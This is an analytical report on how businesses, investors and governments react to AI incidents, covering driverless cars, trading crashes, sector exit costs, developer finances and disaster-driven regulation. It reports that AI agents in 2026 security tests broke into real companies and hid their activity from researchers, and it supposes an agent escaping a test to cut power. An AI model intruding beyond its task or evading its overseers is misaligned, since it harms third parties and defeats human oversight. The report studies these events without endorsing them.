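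Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere, although California's order didn't apply to other states. The halt affected the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It was the second such halt of the year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Since Waymo's cars share their software, a fault found near San Francisco is likely to exist in Miami too.

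Waymo continued to operate on city streets, and Fortune reported in November that it was still giving more than half a million rides a week. According to Waymo's own analysis, its cars had been in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The freeway ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The DMV had taken away all of Cruise's driverless permits but only one part of Waymo's. The DMV may trust Waymo more, but the November incidents also injured nobody, so they are a weak test of how much candour helps.

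### Automated trading

Two earlier accidents involved share-trading software. Most of it followed fixed rules and would hardly count as AI today, but firms used it to make decisions people used to make, and it could do great damage before anyone stepped in.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by about 9 percent and recovered most of the loss within minutes. Regulators traced the start of this "Flash Crash" to an investment firm's program that was selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts. The program adjusted its selling speed to the market's trading volume, without regard to price. High-speed traders' programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. Some shares briefly traded for a penny. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

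On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a firm that handled orders for other brokers, made some 4 million unintended trades in about 45 minutes and lost about $460 million. A technician had left one of eight servers without a software update, and an old, unused function on that server started running again. Knight's shares fell by roughly three-quarters in two days, and some large brokers sent their orders elsewhere. Investors rescued the firm with $400 million within a week.

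Trading firms did not go back to human traders. Getco, a high-speed trading firm, helped rescue Knight and merged with it the following year. The consultancy TABB Group estimated that high-speed traders' share of American stock trading fell from about 60 percent in 2009 to about half by 2012, but the main reasons were calmer markets and thinner profits. Staff at the American futures regulator later found that automated orders made up a growing share of futures trading between 2013 and 2018.

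Exchanges and regulators added safeguards to stop accidents. Within weeks of the Flash Crash, exchanges began pausing trading in any large company's shares when the price moved 10 percent in five minutes. Regulators also required brokers to limit their automated orders, and they fined Knight $12 million for breaking that rule. A firm that went back to human traders would have been slower and more expensive than its competitors. The losses fell mostly on professional investors, and ordinary savers had little reason to demand a ban after either accident.

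### The intrusions of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents divided the work and tried to hide their activity from human researchers, according to CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, estimated that about 700 agents joined the attack itself.

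Similar incidents at other developers soon became public. Between late July and early September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during security tests. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. The fault therefore looked industry-wide, which should have made every developer's customers more nervous.

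The consequences for OpenAI included a lawsuit from California and two pauses in its training work. But the security and technology professionals Tredger (2026) interviewed in October for *Hugging Face incident charged up interest in agentic AI, say pros* saw no retreat among customers. Anna Collard of the security company KnowBe4 said that nobody she spoke to was cancelling agent programmes, though boards were now asking what an agent could reach and who was watching it. Richard Ford of Integrity360 said that customers had asked for AI agents to test their defences because of the headlines.

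Most of these people work for companies that sell security or data software. Those companies benefit when customers adopt agents and also when customers worry about them, so their employees had little reason to report cancellations. They were also describing conversations rather than counting contracts, so better evidence has to come from what businesses did.

### What businesses did after July

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* collects the results. Ramp, a corporate card provider, counts how many of its business customers pay for AI and which supplier they pay. Ramp's earlier figures below come from Сизов (2026), *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*, and its October figures come from Kharazian (2026), *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*.

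| Measure | Before the intrusion | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| American businesses using AI | 21.7% (late June) | 21.8% (late July) | 24.6% (early October) |
| Ramp customers paying OpenAI | 39% (May) | Nearly 40% | 40.6% |
| Ramp customers paying Anthropic | 41% (May) | Nearly 44% | 44.8% |

Each business answers the Census survey only once every 12 weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*), so the fairest comparison is between surveys 12 weeks apart. AI use rose by 1.9 percentage points in the 12 weeks to 28 June and by 2.1 points in the next 12. If the intrusion discouraged businesses from using AI, the effect was too small to see. Among firms with at least 250 employees, whose managers were probably the most likely to have read about Hugging Face, the six-survey average rose from about 30 percent early in the year to 40.7 percent by October.

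Businesses' own forecasts provide another check. From December 2025 to May 2026, between 20 and 23 percent of businesses expected to be using AI within six months (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). By the start of November, 25.0 percent were using it. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that this was 2.3 points more than businesses had predicted six months earlier, before they could have known about the intrusions.

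The November figure may not be comparable with earlier ones because the survey's wording changed. From 19 October, following a presidential order, its questions referred to "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". Willison wondered whether this would affect the answers. The first result with the new wording was 24.2 percent, slightly below the previous one. The rise up to early October came before the change.

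Results also vary from one survey to the next. In health care and social assistance, where an alarming incident might be expected to make people careful, AI use fell from 24.7 percent in late June to 22.0 percent in the survey ending on 12 July. This drop is weak evidence of a reaction, because use had fallen by even more in early February, when nothing comparable had happened. By early October, use had reached 27.6 percent.

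Employees' answers agree with their employers'. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, 53 percent of American employees surveyed by Gallup said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16 percent said they used it daily. A year earlier, the figures were 45 and 10 percent. Two surveys a year apart can't show whether growth paused in July, but they rule out a large and lasting drop.

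The Ramp figures are more useful for detecting a loss of trust in one company. If customers had blamed OpenAI for the Hugging Face attack, some would probably have stopped paying it, but its share of customers rose slightly. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) shows that this share had already levelled off after growing for most of 2025. In August, Сизов reported that OpenAI was growing faster among Ramp's customers than Anthropic, and Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian attributed this to a good new model. Customers were evidently switching suppliers because of quality and price.

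Ramp's customers lean towards technology companies, and *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) points out that a payment doesn't prove anyone is using the product. A company could cut back sharply and still count as a customer. Spending is a better guide to cutbacks, and it reached a new peak in October, 1.65 percent above September. The heaviest-spending 1 percent of firms paid a median of $10,200 per employee that month. *Corporate America’s Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) gives the July figure as $7,400. If the two figures are comparable, spending per employee in that group rose 38 percent in three months.

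Growth at the two largest suppliers was slow by then. In October, businesses' spending on model use rose by 2.1 percent at OpenAI and 0.5 percent at Anthropic. Kharazian attributes the slow growth to falling prices, weak demand outside technology and finance, and weakening spending by engineering teams, and does not list safety among the causes. He also estimates that 1 percent of businesses supply 80 percent of the two companies' revenue from this market. Surveys that count every business equally could therefore miss a major withdrawal if a few hundred of the largest spenders left together. The October figures show no sign of such a withdrawal.

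### Investors and share prices

Investors didn't retreat either. On 3 September, less than two months after the attack on Hugging Face, Nvidia agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*), about 86 times its revenue (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*). One of the professionals Tredger interviewed took the deal as proof that nobody was abandoning open AI infrastructure. But Hugging Face was the victim, and being attacked doesn't usually make a company worthless. Anthropic's share sale in November is better evidence, because Anthropic had caused some of the intrusions and investors bought shares after it had described them.

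Data-centre construction has kept growing. If cautious investors were withdrawing, a halt in new building would be the first sign to expect. In June, Goldman Sachs estimated that American construction tied to data centres employed 212,000 more people than the normal trend would imply. By December, Lichtenberg reports, its estimate was 319,000. Much of this work had been started, or at least financed, before July, so the figure would be slow to reflect a loss of confidence.

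OpenAI had no publicly traded shares in July, which rules out the most obvious event study. Very little research examines how AI incidents affect share prices. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) examined five American companies and found an average short-term loss of 21.04 percent relative to the market. The financial industry as a whole lost 0.13 percent over three days.

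The first number is startling for a bank, but a single company can account for most of an average of five. If one company's shares fell by 75 percent, as Knight's did, and the other four fell by 7.5 percent each, the average would be 21 percent. The industry's loss is smaller than the movement on an ordinary trading day. The study also found that firms with AI incidents had lower cash flows and a higher risk of bankruptcy than firms without them, though badly run firms may be more prone to both AI incidents and financial trouble.

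Research on cyberattacks, which the 2026 intrusions resemble, suggests caution about such results. Marechal, Celeny and colleagues, in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, studied incidents from 2012 to 2022. Share prices become more erratic around an incident, and different companies' shares tend to move together. Both can make chance movements look like a reaction. After correcting for these common problems, the researchers found no statistically significant effect across the market.

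A larger study of AI would have many cases to choose from. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) classifies the publicly reported responses to AI incidents in 9,705 database entries. It covers what organisations did after a failure, but not how many customers they lost.

### Why these incidents are a poor test

Nobody is known to have died in the 2026 intrusions, and the losses were small for companies of that size. More importantly, the products still worked. A business could use ChatGPT to draft contracts just as well after the attack on Hugging Face as before it. The agents had been running in a test, and their victim was another technology company. A few people may have come to think an accident was more likely, but most customers had no reason to expect a larger loss themselves.

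Few businesses were relying on unsupervised agents. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Stevens (2026) found that businesses' AI use follows the working week, like their other spending. If agents were working around the clock, businesses would use nearly as much AI on Sundays as on Tuesdays. A firm whose staff direct every task could reasonably conclude from reports of runaway agents that it had little to worry about, though that might change in a few years.

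Rapid growth can also hide businesses that stop using AI. If one in 50 of the businesses using AI in late June had given it up because of the intrusion, the Census figure would have lost about 0.4 percentage points, which new users were adding back every two or three weeks. A company that switched off its agents but kept its chatbot wouldn't have changed the figure.

The record on driverless cars includes a death, but in 2018 almost nobody depended on the cars or could buy a ride in one, so passengers lost no service when Uber stopped its tests. When Cruise later lost its permits, its passengers in San Francisco could take a Waymo or an ordinary taxi.

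Small accidents may be a poor guide even to whether a major one would help or hurt a company's rivals. Ho and colleagues found that investors expected rival airlines to gain after minor air crashes, but to lose along with the airline that crashed after the deadliest ones. Waymo's growth after Cruise's accident fits the pattern for minor crashes. No AI accident has yet been deadly enough to test whether rivals would lose after a major one.

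## Which sectors could stop using AI, and which could not?

After a major AI disaster, some sectors could stop using AI quickly while others would hardly reduce their use, because their substitutes differ so much. A school could go back to textbooks the next morning. A bank would find it much harder to give up the software that screens its card payments, because customers make far too many payments for staff to check by hand. Both would stop using AI once their best substitute was worth more to them, after allowing for cost and danger.

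### Two school districts that didn't wait for a disaster

On 2 September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States restricted students' use of AI. New York City banned it through eighth grade (about age 14) for the coming school year and limited high-school students to a few approved tools (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). Later that day, Los Angeles announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI on district devices for all of its roughly 378,000 students. New York's ban affects nearly 600,000 students (Klein, 2026, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use*), bringing the total to almost a million.

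No accident prompted either decision. *A growing movement wants AI out of schools* (Walker, 2026) reports that parents complained that schools were experimenting on children with unproven technology. In March, New York had proposed milder rules that left most decisions about student use to individual teachers. Parents protested so strongly that the city shelved the proposal and paused software purchases over the summer.

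The same two districts had blocked ChatGPT before, in the winter of 2022 to 2023. New York's schools chancellor was ready to "embrace" it by May, and Los Angeles was considering looser rules by August. The new restrictions may last longer because they have organised supporters. A New York coalition of teachers, parents and students wants a complete two-year moratorium, and Mills Rodrigo expects strong opposition if either district tries to reverse its restrictions.

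Schools meet several of the conditions for abandonment. Teachers taught without AI until recently, parents worry about any danger to children, and a few officials can order a halt. But even in schools the withdrawal is partial. New York's staff can still use AI, and neither district controls what children do on their own phones at home. Most other districts have avoided outright bans.

### Eight sectors compared

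The table lists eight sectors, ordered roughly from the easiest to the hardest in which to stop using AI. The times are rough judgements because hardly anyone has tried to stop.

| Sector | Best substitute | Time needed to return to it | Who bears the loss from an accident | Who can order a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schools | Teachers, textbooks, older software | Days | Students | School districts, governments |
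| Consumer chatbots | Search engines, other people | Minutes | Users and their families | Developers, national regulators |
| Transport (driverless taxis) | Human drivers | Days, while enough drivers remain | Passengers and other road users | Vehicle regulators |
| Customer service | Human agents | Weeks to months | The firm and its customers | Mostly the firm itself |
| Health care | Doctors and nurses working unaided | Days for paperwork, years where specialists are scarce | Patients | Hospitals, medical regulators |
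| Banking | Fixed rules and human reviewers | Months for lending, with no full substitute in fraud checks | Banks and account holders | Bank regulators |
| Software development | Programmers writing the code themselves | Months to years | The firm and everyone who uses its software | Mostly the firm itself |
| Defence | Officers, analysts and older systems | Years | Soldiers and civilians | Heads of government, defence ministries |

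A regulator can block a *consumer chatbot* quickly but may not keep people away from it. Italy's data-protection authority made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks in spring 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, found that Italians soon increased their use of tools that bypass internet blocks. After a catastrophe, more users might choose to stay away, particularly if chatbots had caused it.

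*Driverless taxis* are easy to replace while human drivers still work the same streets. Vehicle regulators can also act quickly, as California's did with Cruise. But if driverless cars had taken most of a city's trade for ten years, many drivers would have found other work, and passengers would have to wait for them to come back. Software that plans delivery routes would probably survive any ban, since a bad route rarely hurts anyone.

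In *customer service*, firms could go back to human agents fairly quickly, since an agent needs only weeks of training. The Swedish payments company Klarna has already partly done so. In 2024 it said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 agents, but in 2025 it began recruiting people again because its chief executive thought cost-cutting had lowered the quality of service. A disaster elsewhere would give other firms little reason to follow, however, because a wrong answer about a refund is annoying but seldom dangerous. Few regulators have the power to order a general halt, so each firm would decide for itself.

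*Health care* contains several markets for AI. If a hospital switches off the software that types up doctors' notes, doctors can type their own, though they would work longer days. A hospital short of radiologists would have more trouble replacing software that helps read scans. Faulty software could harm patients, but so could a tired doctor who misses a tumour while working without it. Hospital managers might still switch the software off to avoid being blamed for its errors.

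*Banks* have used neural networks, a form of AI that learns from examples, to catch card fraud since the early 1990s. Fixed rules, such as blocking every large foreign purchase, would stop more honest customers and miss more thieves. Banks could more easily give up AI in chatbots or in lending, though loan applicants would wait longer for a decision. Regulators supervise banks closely and could order them to stop either use. Banks would probably drop the newest uses of AI and keep the older ones under names that attract less attention.

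*Software development* was easier to separate from AI in 2023 than it is now. Kreitmeir and Raschky first estimated that Italian programmers' output halved for two working days after Italy blocked ChatGPT. Their later analysis of a larger sample found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more, while experienced ones completed fewer routine tasks. Programmers then used AI mainly as an assistant, but Nolan quotes Anthropic's statement that its models now write "a large and growing share of our code". Few outsiders could enforce a halt, because finished code doesn't reliably show who or what wrote it.

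In *defence*, a single leader can order a halt, but no government wants to stop while its opponents continue. President Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's technology left federal agencies free to use other AI. Even this limited step was contested in court. Nolan reports that a federal court largely sided with Anthropic in August, that in September a divided appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk, and that Anthropic then asked the full court to rehear the case. After a fatal failure, a military would most likely change suppliers or restrict particular weapons.

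### Why leaving gets harder

People lose skills they don't practise. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examines four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. Before the clinics adopted AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in only 22.4 percent of the examinations they still did without AI. The study covered three months on either side of the change, and a heavier workload may explain part of the drop. If the finding holds elsewhere, a hospital that stops using AI will for a time do worse than it did before adopting it.

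The staff who did the work before AI may also have left. A call centre can rehire within months, but an American radiologist needs at least nine years of training after university. The same problem could develop among programmers if companies stop hiring beginners because AI does their work. These companies would notice nothing for several years, since their senior staff would still be there. By the time they wanted to give up AI, nobody would have learned the job well enough to replace those senior staff.

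AI also lets a company build more software than its staff could maintain without it. Suppose ten programmers can maintain a million lines of code on their own and five million with AI tools. Without the tools, a company with five million lines would have to hire 40 more programmers or drop four-fifths of its code. The new programmers would also need time to understand code that perhaps no one had ever read closely.

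Governments have faced a similar problem with much older software. In April 2020, New Jersey's governor appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959, because the state was struggling to process a flood of unemployment claims on its old systems. COBOL programmers became scarce over decades, but a company that relies on AI to write its code could run short of people able to maintain it within a few years.

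Many users would not know everything they had to switch off. Suppliers have built AI into search engines, word processors, phones and security cameras, often by updating products customers already had. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, says it is very difficult, and maybe impossible, to turn off generative AI across a school district. A hospital would have a harder task, because some of its machines can't work without their software. Customers who wanted to stop using AI might be able to disable only the parts they could see, much as European shoppers avoided only the genetically modified food they could identify.

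### Copies, foreign suppliers and AI-enabled attacks

A government can stop a service such as ChatGPT by ordering the company to switch off its servers, but it cannot stop an open-weight model this way, because the model can run without an internet connection and nobody has a list of the computers that hold copies. The United States had a similar experience with PGP, an encryption program that Phil Zimmermann released in 1991. American export law treated strong encryption as a weapon, and after copies spread abroad, customs officials investigated Zimmermann for three years. The investigation ended in 1996 without charges, and people around the world continued to use the program.

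A ban would still make open-weight models much less useful. The largest ones need expensive machines, which many users rent from cloud companies, and a government can order those companies to stop running the models. Law-abiding developers would stop publishing corrections and improvements, and a listed company could hardly use a banned model openly. Only hobbyists, criminals and firms willing to take the risk would keep using the models, a far smaller market than today's.

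Without a ban, customers who had lost trust in a large developer could switch to open-weight models instead of leaving the market. Axios quoted Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, who said that some open models were as good as Anthropic's "without the price tag". A company could run such a model on its own machines and decide for itself when to update it. But the model would be no safer if a training method shared by open and closed models had caused the disaster.

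Foreign suppliers also limit withdrawal. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish capable open-weight models, and a halt in the United States wouldn't bind them. American firms that stopped using AI would have to compete with foreign firms that still used it. Suppose a software company's work costs 100 without AI and 80 with it, and a foreign rival using AI charges 90. If the American company matched that price without AI, it would lose 10 on every contract. A school in Los Angeles has no such competitor, which is another reason that schools could stop using AI and software companies would resist.

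A cyberattack carried out with AI might even increase demand for AI. Suppose criminals used to take 30 days to exploit a newly published software flaw, and a company's staff took 20 days to fix it. If AI cuts the criminals' time to two days, the company is exposed for 18 days. AI tools that find and repair flaws faster would then be worth more than before the attack, even to managers who had come to fear AI.

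In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, an American security company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded thousands of flights. Later that year CrowdStrike still reported keeping about 97 percent of its existing subscription revenue. It had offered customers generous terms, and large firms need time to replace security software, but many customers also thought it too dangerous to go without. The same need for protection could keep firms buying AI security tools after an AI catastrophe. It would not support sales of AI tutors or driverless taxis, so total demand for AI could still fall.

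### Bills that stay when customers leave

The AI market's finances look less secure than its customer base. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX expect to spend up to $828 billion in 2026 on data centres, chips and other infrastructure. In the third quarter, all of them except Microsoft spent more on such investments than their operations brought in. On 30 October, without any AI accident, companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly because investors were worried about this spending and partly because the chipmaker Intel issued a poor forecast.

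Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have also committed to about $1.3 trillion in future leases, some lasting 30 years, and $1.9 trillion in other orders, according to a Bloomberg count cited in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). The total is an imperfect measure of AI spending because each company reports its commitments differently and some of the money is for other things.

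AI developers are more exposed than the largest of these companies because they have no older business to support them. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use. Anthropic states in its share-sale filing that customers can often reduce their use or leave with little or no notice.

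Anthropic can't leave its own suppliers so easily. Its contracts with Microsoft, Google and Amazon require minimum spending "regardless of actual usage", and it can end them only if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it (Zinner 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). The three minimums total at least $276.2 billion (Sean 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*), but Anthropic's customers had only about $10.8 billion of future purchases under contract in June. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who agree to fixed minimums.

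An example shows why fixed commitments matter. A firm with revenue of 100 a year and fixed commitments of 80 has a surplus of 20.

| Situation | Revenue | Fixed commitments | Surplus or deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an accident | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Revenue falls by 30 percent | 70 | 80 | −10 |
| The same fall, but the firm can cancel a quarter of its commitments | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| No fall, but the firm has committed itself to 120 in the hope of earning 150 | 100 | 120 | −20 |

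If revenue falls by 30 percent, the firm's surplus becomes a deficit of 10. The right to cancel a quarter of its commitments would save the firm. In the last case, the firm gets into financial trouble without losing any customers, because it has ordered computing capacity for growth that does not happen.

Anthropic has some features of that last case. Figures from Sacra, an investment-research site, imply third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the company has $70.7 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, due in the 12 months after September. Its revenue therefore has to grow to cover these bills, even before it pays its staff.

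Anthropic also has a large reserve. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts it at $131 billion and notes that the company took in $3.9 billion more than it spent in the first half of the year. The reserve would get Anthropic through a bad year, but perhaps not through several. EconoTimes reports that $451.6 billion of its obligations fall before the end of 2030. At $68 billion a year, Anthropic would earn about $290 billion by then. Even with the reserve added, it would be about $30 billion short before paying wages. The proceeds of its November share sale would help fill the gap.

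Anthropic can also reduce some of its costs. From early 2027, it can cancel its agreements with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, says the company plans for a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning it expects to do better about nine times in ten. A major catastrophe would probably be one of the cases in which it does not.

### Dependence against debt

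Optimists can point to the lower half of the table. Banks and software companies can't easily stop using AI, so they would keep paying for it through a scare, and they would depend more on their suppliers with each year of lost skills. Google and Amazon both own shares in Anthropic and sell it computing power. If it failed, they would lose both an investment and a customer, so they have good reason to accept late payment.

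But dependent customers may not bring in enough revenue to cover a developer's fixed costs. Suppose that 60 percent of its revenue comes from customers who can't leave and 40 percent from customers who can. If the second group's revenue falls by three-quarters as customers leave, total revenue falls by 30 percent and the firm in the example goes into deficit. New loans might also be harder to get when the firm most needed them. Google has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $20 billion more, but Zinner reports that Google can defer money tied to revenue targets if Anthropic misses them.

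Dependence therefore protects the use of AI better than it protects the companies that sell it. Those companies are most at risk while they are ordering capacity years ahead of demand, because a pause in growth could hurt them almost as much as losing customers. Microsoft, which earned nearly $134 billion in its latest financial year, could absorb a bad investment that would ruin a smaller firm. Trouble at several large companies at once would be harder to contain. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, warns that it could spread through the wider economy and leave AI's other customers with less to spend.

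A technology can survive a wave of bankruptcies. British railway shares lost more than half their value in the late 1840s, while the trains kept running and the network more than doubled in length. In the first half of 2026, according to Kahn, Anthropic's direct cost of serving its customers was $2.4 billion, on revenue of $16.28 billion. A buyer who acquired its models without its long contracts could probably keep selling access to them at a profit, even if nobody would pay to train their successors.

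## Would governments shut AI down or make it safe enough to keep?

A bank that relies on its fraud software won't give it up voluntarily, but a government could order the bank to stop using it. Whether a government would do so after an AI catastrophe depends a good deal on what its legislators were debating before the catastrophe.

The American political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how disasters lead to new laws in *After Disaster* (1997). He used the term "focusing event" for a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or shows that worse harm is possible. The harm is concentrated in one place or group, and policymakers learn of the event at about the same time as the public, so neither can decide how to describe it before the other hears of it. A blackout caused by AI agents would fit this definition, but the spread of delusions among chatbot users would be too gradual.

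Birkland compared hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Politicians usually paid more attention to a problem after a disaster, but that attention led to new laws less often. Much depended on whether organised groups were ready to use the event. Scientists and engineers pressed for earthquake research and safer buildings, but few did the same for hurricanes. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power were both well organised, and each side saw Three Mile Island as support for its own view.

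The clearest success was the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which raised shipowners' liability for spills and required new tankers to have double hulls. Congress had been discussing a national liability law since the mid-1970s, but members couldn't agree on whether it should override stricter state laws. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. Within 17 months Congress had passed the act, which let the stricter state laws stand. Tankers went on carrying oil, but one planned expansion of the industry stopped. A Senate committee had approved a bill to allow drilling in an Alaskan wildlife refuge eight days before the spill, and the bill stalled afterwards.

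Congress has been having the same argument over state AI laws, and campaigners were already using the incidents of summer 2026 to press their case. In September, more than a dozen groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked Senate leaders for binding safety standards and for states to keep the right to go further, in a letter published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The companies have proposals too. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describes a leaked draft that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, and argues that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. AI looks more like nuclear power than like hurricanes because it has organised groups on both sides.

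### Two laws that helped an industry grow

On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Both crews were flying outside controlled airspace, where pilots were responsible for avoiding other aircraft. A controller knew that both aircraft would be at 21,000 feet but had no duty to warn them. Congress then paid for more radar and controllers. In spring 1958 two collisions between airliners and military jets killed another 61 people, and that August Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency, which took charge of both civil and military air traffic.

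By 1970 American airlines were carrying more than three times as many passengers as in 1956. Jets and cheaper flights explain most of the increase, but it would have been very dangerous under the old rules. If the number of aircraft in the same airspace triples, the number of pairs that could collide rises about ninefold. An airline couldn't solve this problem alone, however careful its pilots were, because it didn't control other aircraft.

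The other law followed a poisoning. Sulfanilamide was one of the first drugs that worked against bacterial infections. In 1937 the Massengill company of Tennessee sold a liquid version with diethylene glycol, a poisonous relative of antifreeze, as the solvent. The law at the time didn't require safety tests, and the company had checked only the flavour, appearance and smell. The medicine killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Federal inspectors could seize it only because Massengill had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it didn't.

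A bill to strengthen the drug law, stuck in Congress since 1933, passed in June 1938. It required manufacturers to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, and let them sell it after 60 days unless the government objected. Doctors kept prescribing sulfa drugs, and American soldiers carried sulfa powder in the Second World War. Patients had nothing comparable until penicillin, so many would have taken the drugs even without the new law. But the law gave doctors a reason to trust a new medicine from a company they had never heard of, and it is hard for a company to provide that reason by itself.

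Such rules can also slow an industry down. After the thalidomide disaster, Congress required manufacturers to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe, and to wait for government approval before selling them. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half, though other researchers think the law caused only part of the drop. An AI law modelled on drug regulation might likewise reduce the number of new models while hospitals kept using the ones they had.

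### September 2001 or Covid-19?

People who study the dangers of AI have argued for years about whether a disaster would lead to serious limits on the technology. One of the fullest exchanges began in 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum, with the post *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*. The post responds to pessimists who argue that governments would ignore an AI disaster because they did very little about the next pandemic after Covid-19 killed millions of people.

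The post replies that most people saw Covid as a natural event, with no industry to punish. It predicts that AI research would nearly shut down if the media could pin millions of deaths on one technology company. The American response would be very large, though much of it would be foolish, like the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001: "There'd be a TSA and a war in the wrong country". The TSA is the airport security agency that Congress set up that November.

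The post relies heavily on the claim that Three Mile Island made new American reactors too expensive to build. Utilities had already cancelled many reactors before the accident, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. The comparison with September 2001 doesn't clearly suggest a shutdown either. The government grounded all civil flights for about two days, but eleven days after the attacks it offered the airlines up to $15 billion in cash and loan guarantees. By the summer of 2004 they were carrying as many passengers as before. However, the airlines were victims, and Congress would have less sympathy for a company whose own model had caused the damage.

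The history of risky virus research supports the post's main point better than its own examples do, because American officials acted faster on small accidents with a known cause than on an enormous disaster whose cause was uncertain. In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and a dangerous strain of bird flu. Nobody died, but by October the government had paused funding for experiments that might make certain viruses more dangerous. The pause lasted until December 2017. Covid killed millions, but a comparable order didn't come until May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began. By then the White House had decided that the virus came from a Chinese laboratory, which many scientists still dispute.

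Several people objected to the post. One thought its title too confident, since a disaster might just as easily speed AI up, and doubted that a disaster would make a government that was handling AI badly start handling it well. Another expected Congress to write rules that seemed sensible to its members, and perhaps to ban useful safety work by accident. A third pointed out that nuclear regulation had hardly affected nuclear weapons. By analogy, the public might lose the right to buy AI chips while the big laboratories carried on.

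Another reply suggested that governments find it easier to restrict an industry than to prepare for a pandemic, because voters notice the money spent on preparation but not the growth that a restriction prevents. That was a fair point about AI in 2022, but it is weaker now that a halt would leave half-built data centres and unemployed builders in many politicians' districts.

One reply argued that a ban's success would depend on what hardware the technology needs. Governments have failed to suppress encryption, which runs on any laptop, but they have made nuclear reactors very hard to build. Frontier AI is now somewhat like both, because inspectors could find the data centres that train new models but couldn't find every copy of an old model.

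Few people in these arguments give numbers. In a separate online discussion, one commenter who claimed no special knowledge guessed what would happen after a sudden catastrophe that killed at least a million people in or near the developed world. The commenter gave a more than 75 percent chance that nearly all seriously dangerous AI work would stop for a month, and a more than 50 percent chance that it would stop for a year. Another participant expected no such halt and offered to bet about $20.

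The estimate also assumed that everyone knew AI had caused the catastrophe. If that were true of only half of such catastrophes, and governments never stopped the work in the other half, a 50 percent chance of a year-long halt would fall to 25 percent.

### Who gets the blame

A government could respond most easily to an accident at a known company. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a developer's test and shuts down a region's electricity. The developer would have records of what the agent did, and regulators would know whose servers to switch off. California's lawsuit over the July intrusion shows how quickly officials can act against a company that has admitted its part. Even so, regulators would have a stronger case for stopping that company's tests than for stopping a rival's medical software.

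When someone misuses AI, the blame is split among several parties. In the South Korean bank thefts of 2026, according to Curi, a hacker from China allegedly stole data with tools based on Chinese models, including DeepSeek, then asked Anthropic's Claude Code for help finding places to sell it. A politician could reasonably blame the hacker, China, either AI developer or the banks' security. Several obvious remedies, such as prosecuting the hacker, checking customers' identities and improving the banks' defences, would leave AI on sale.

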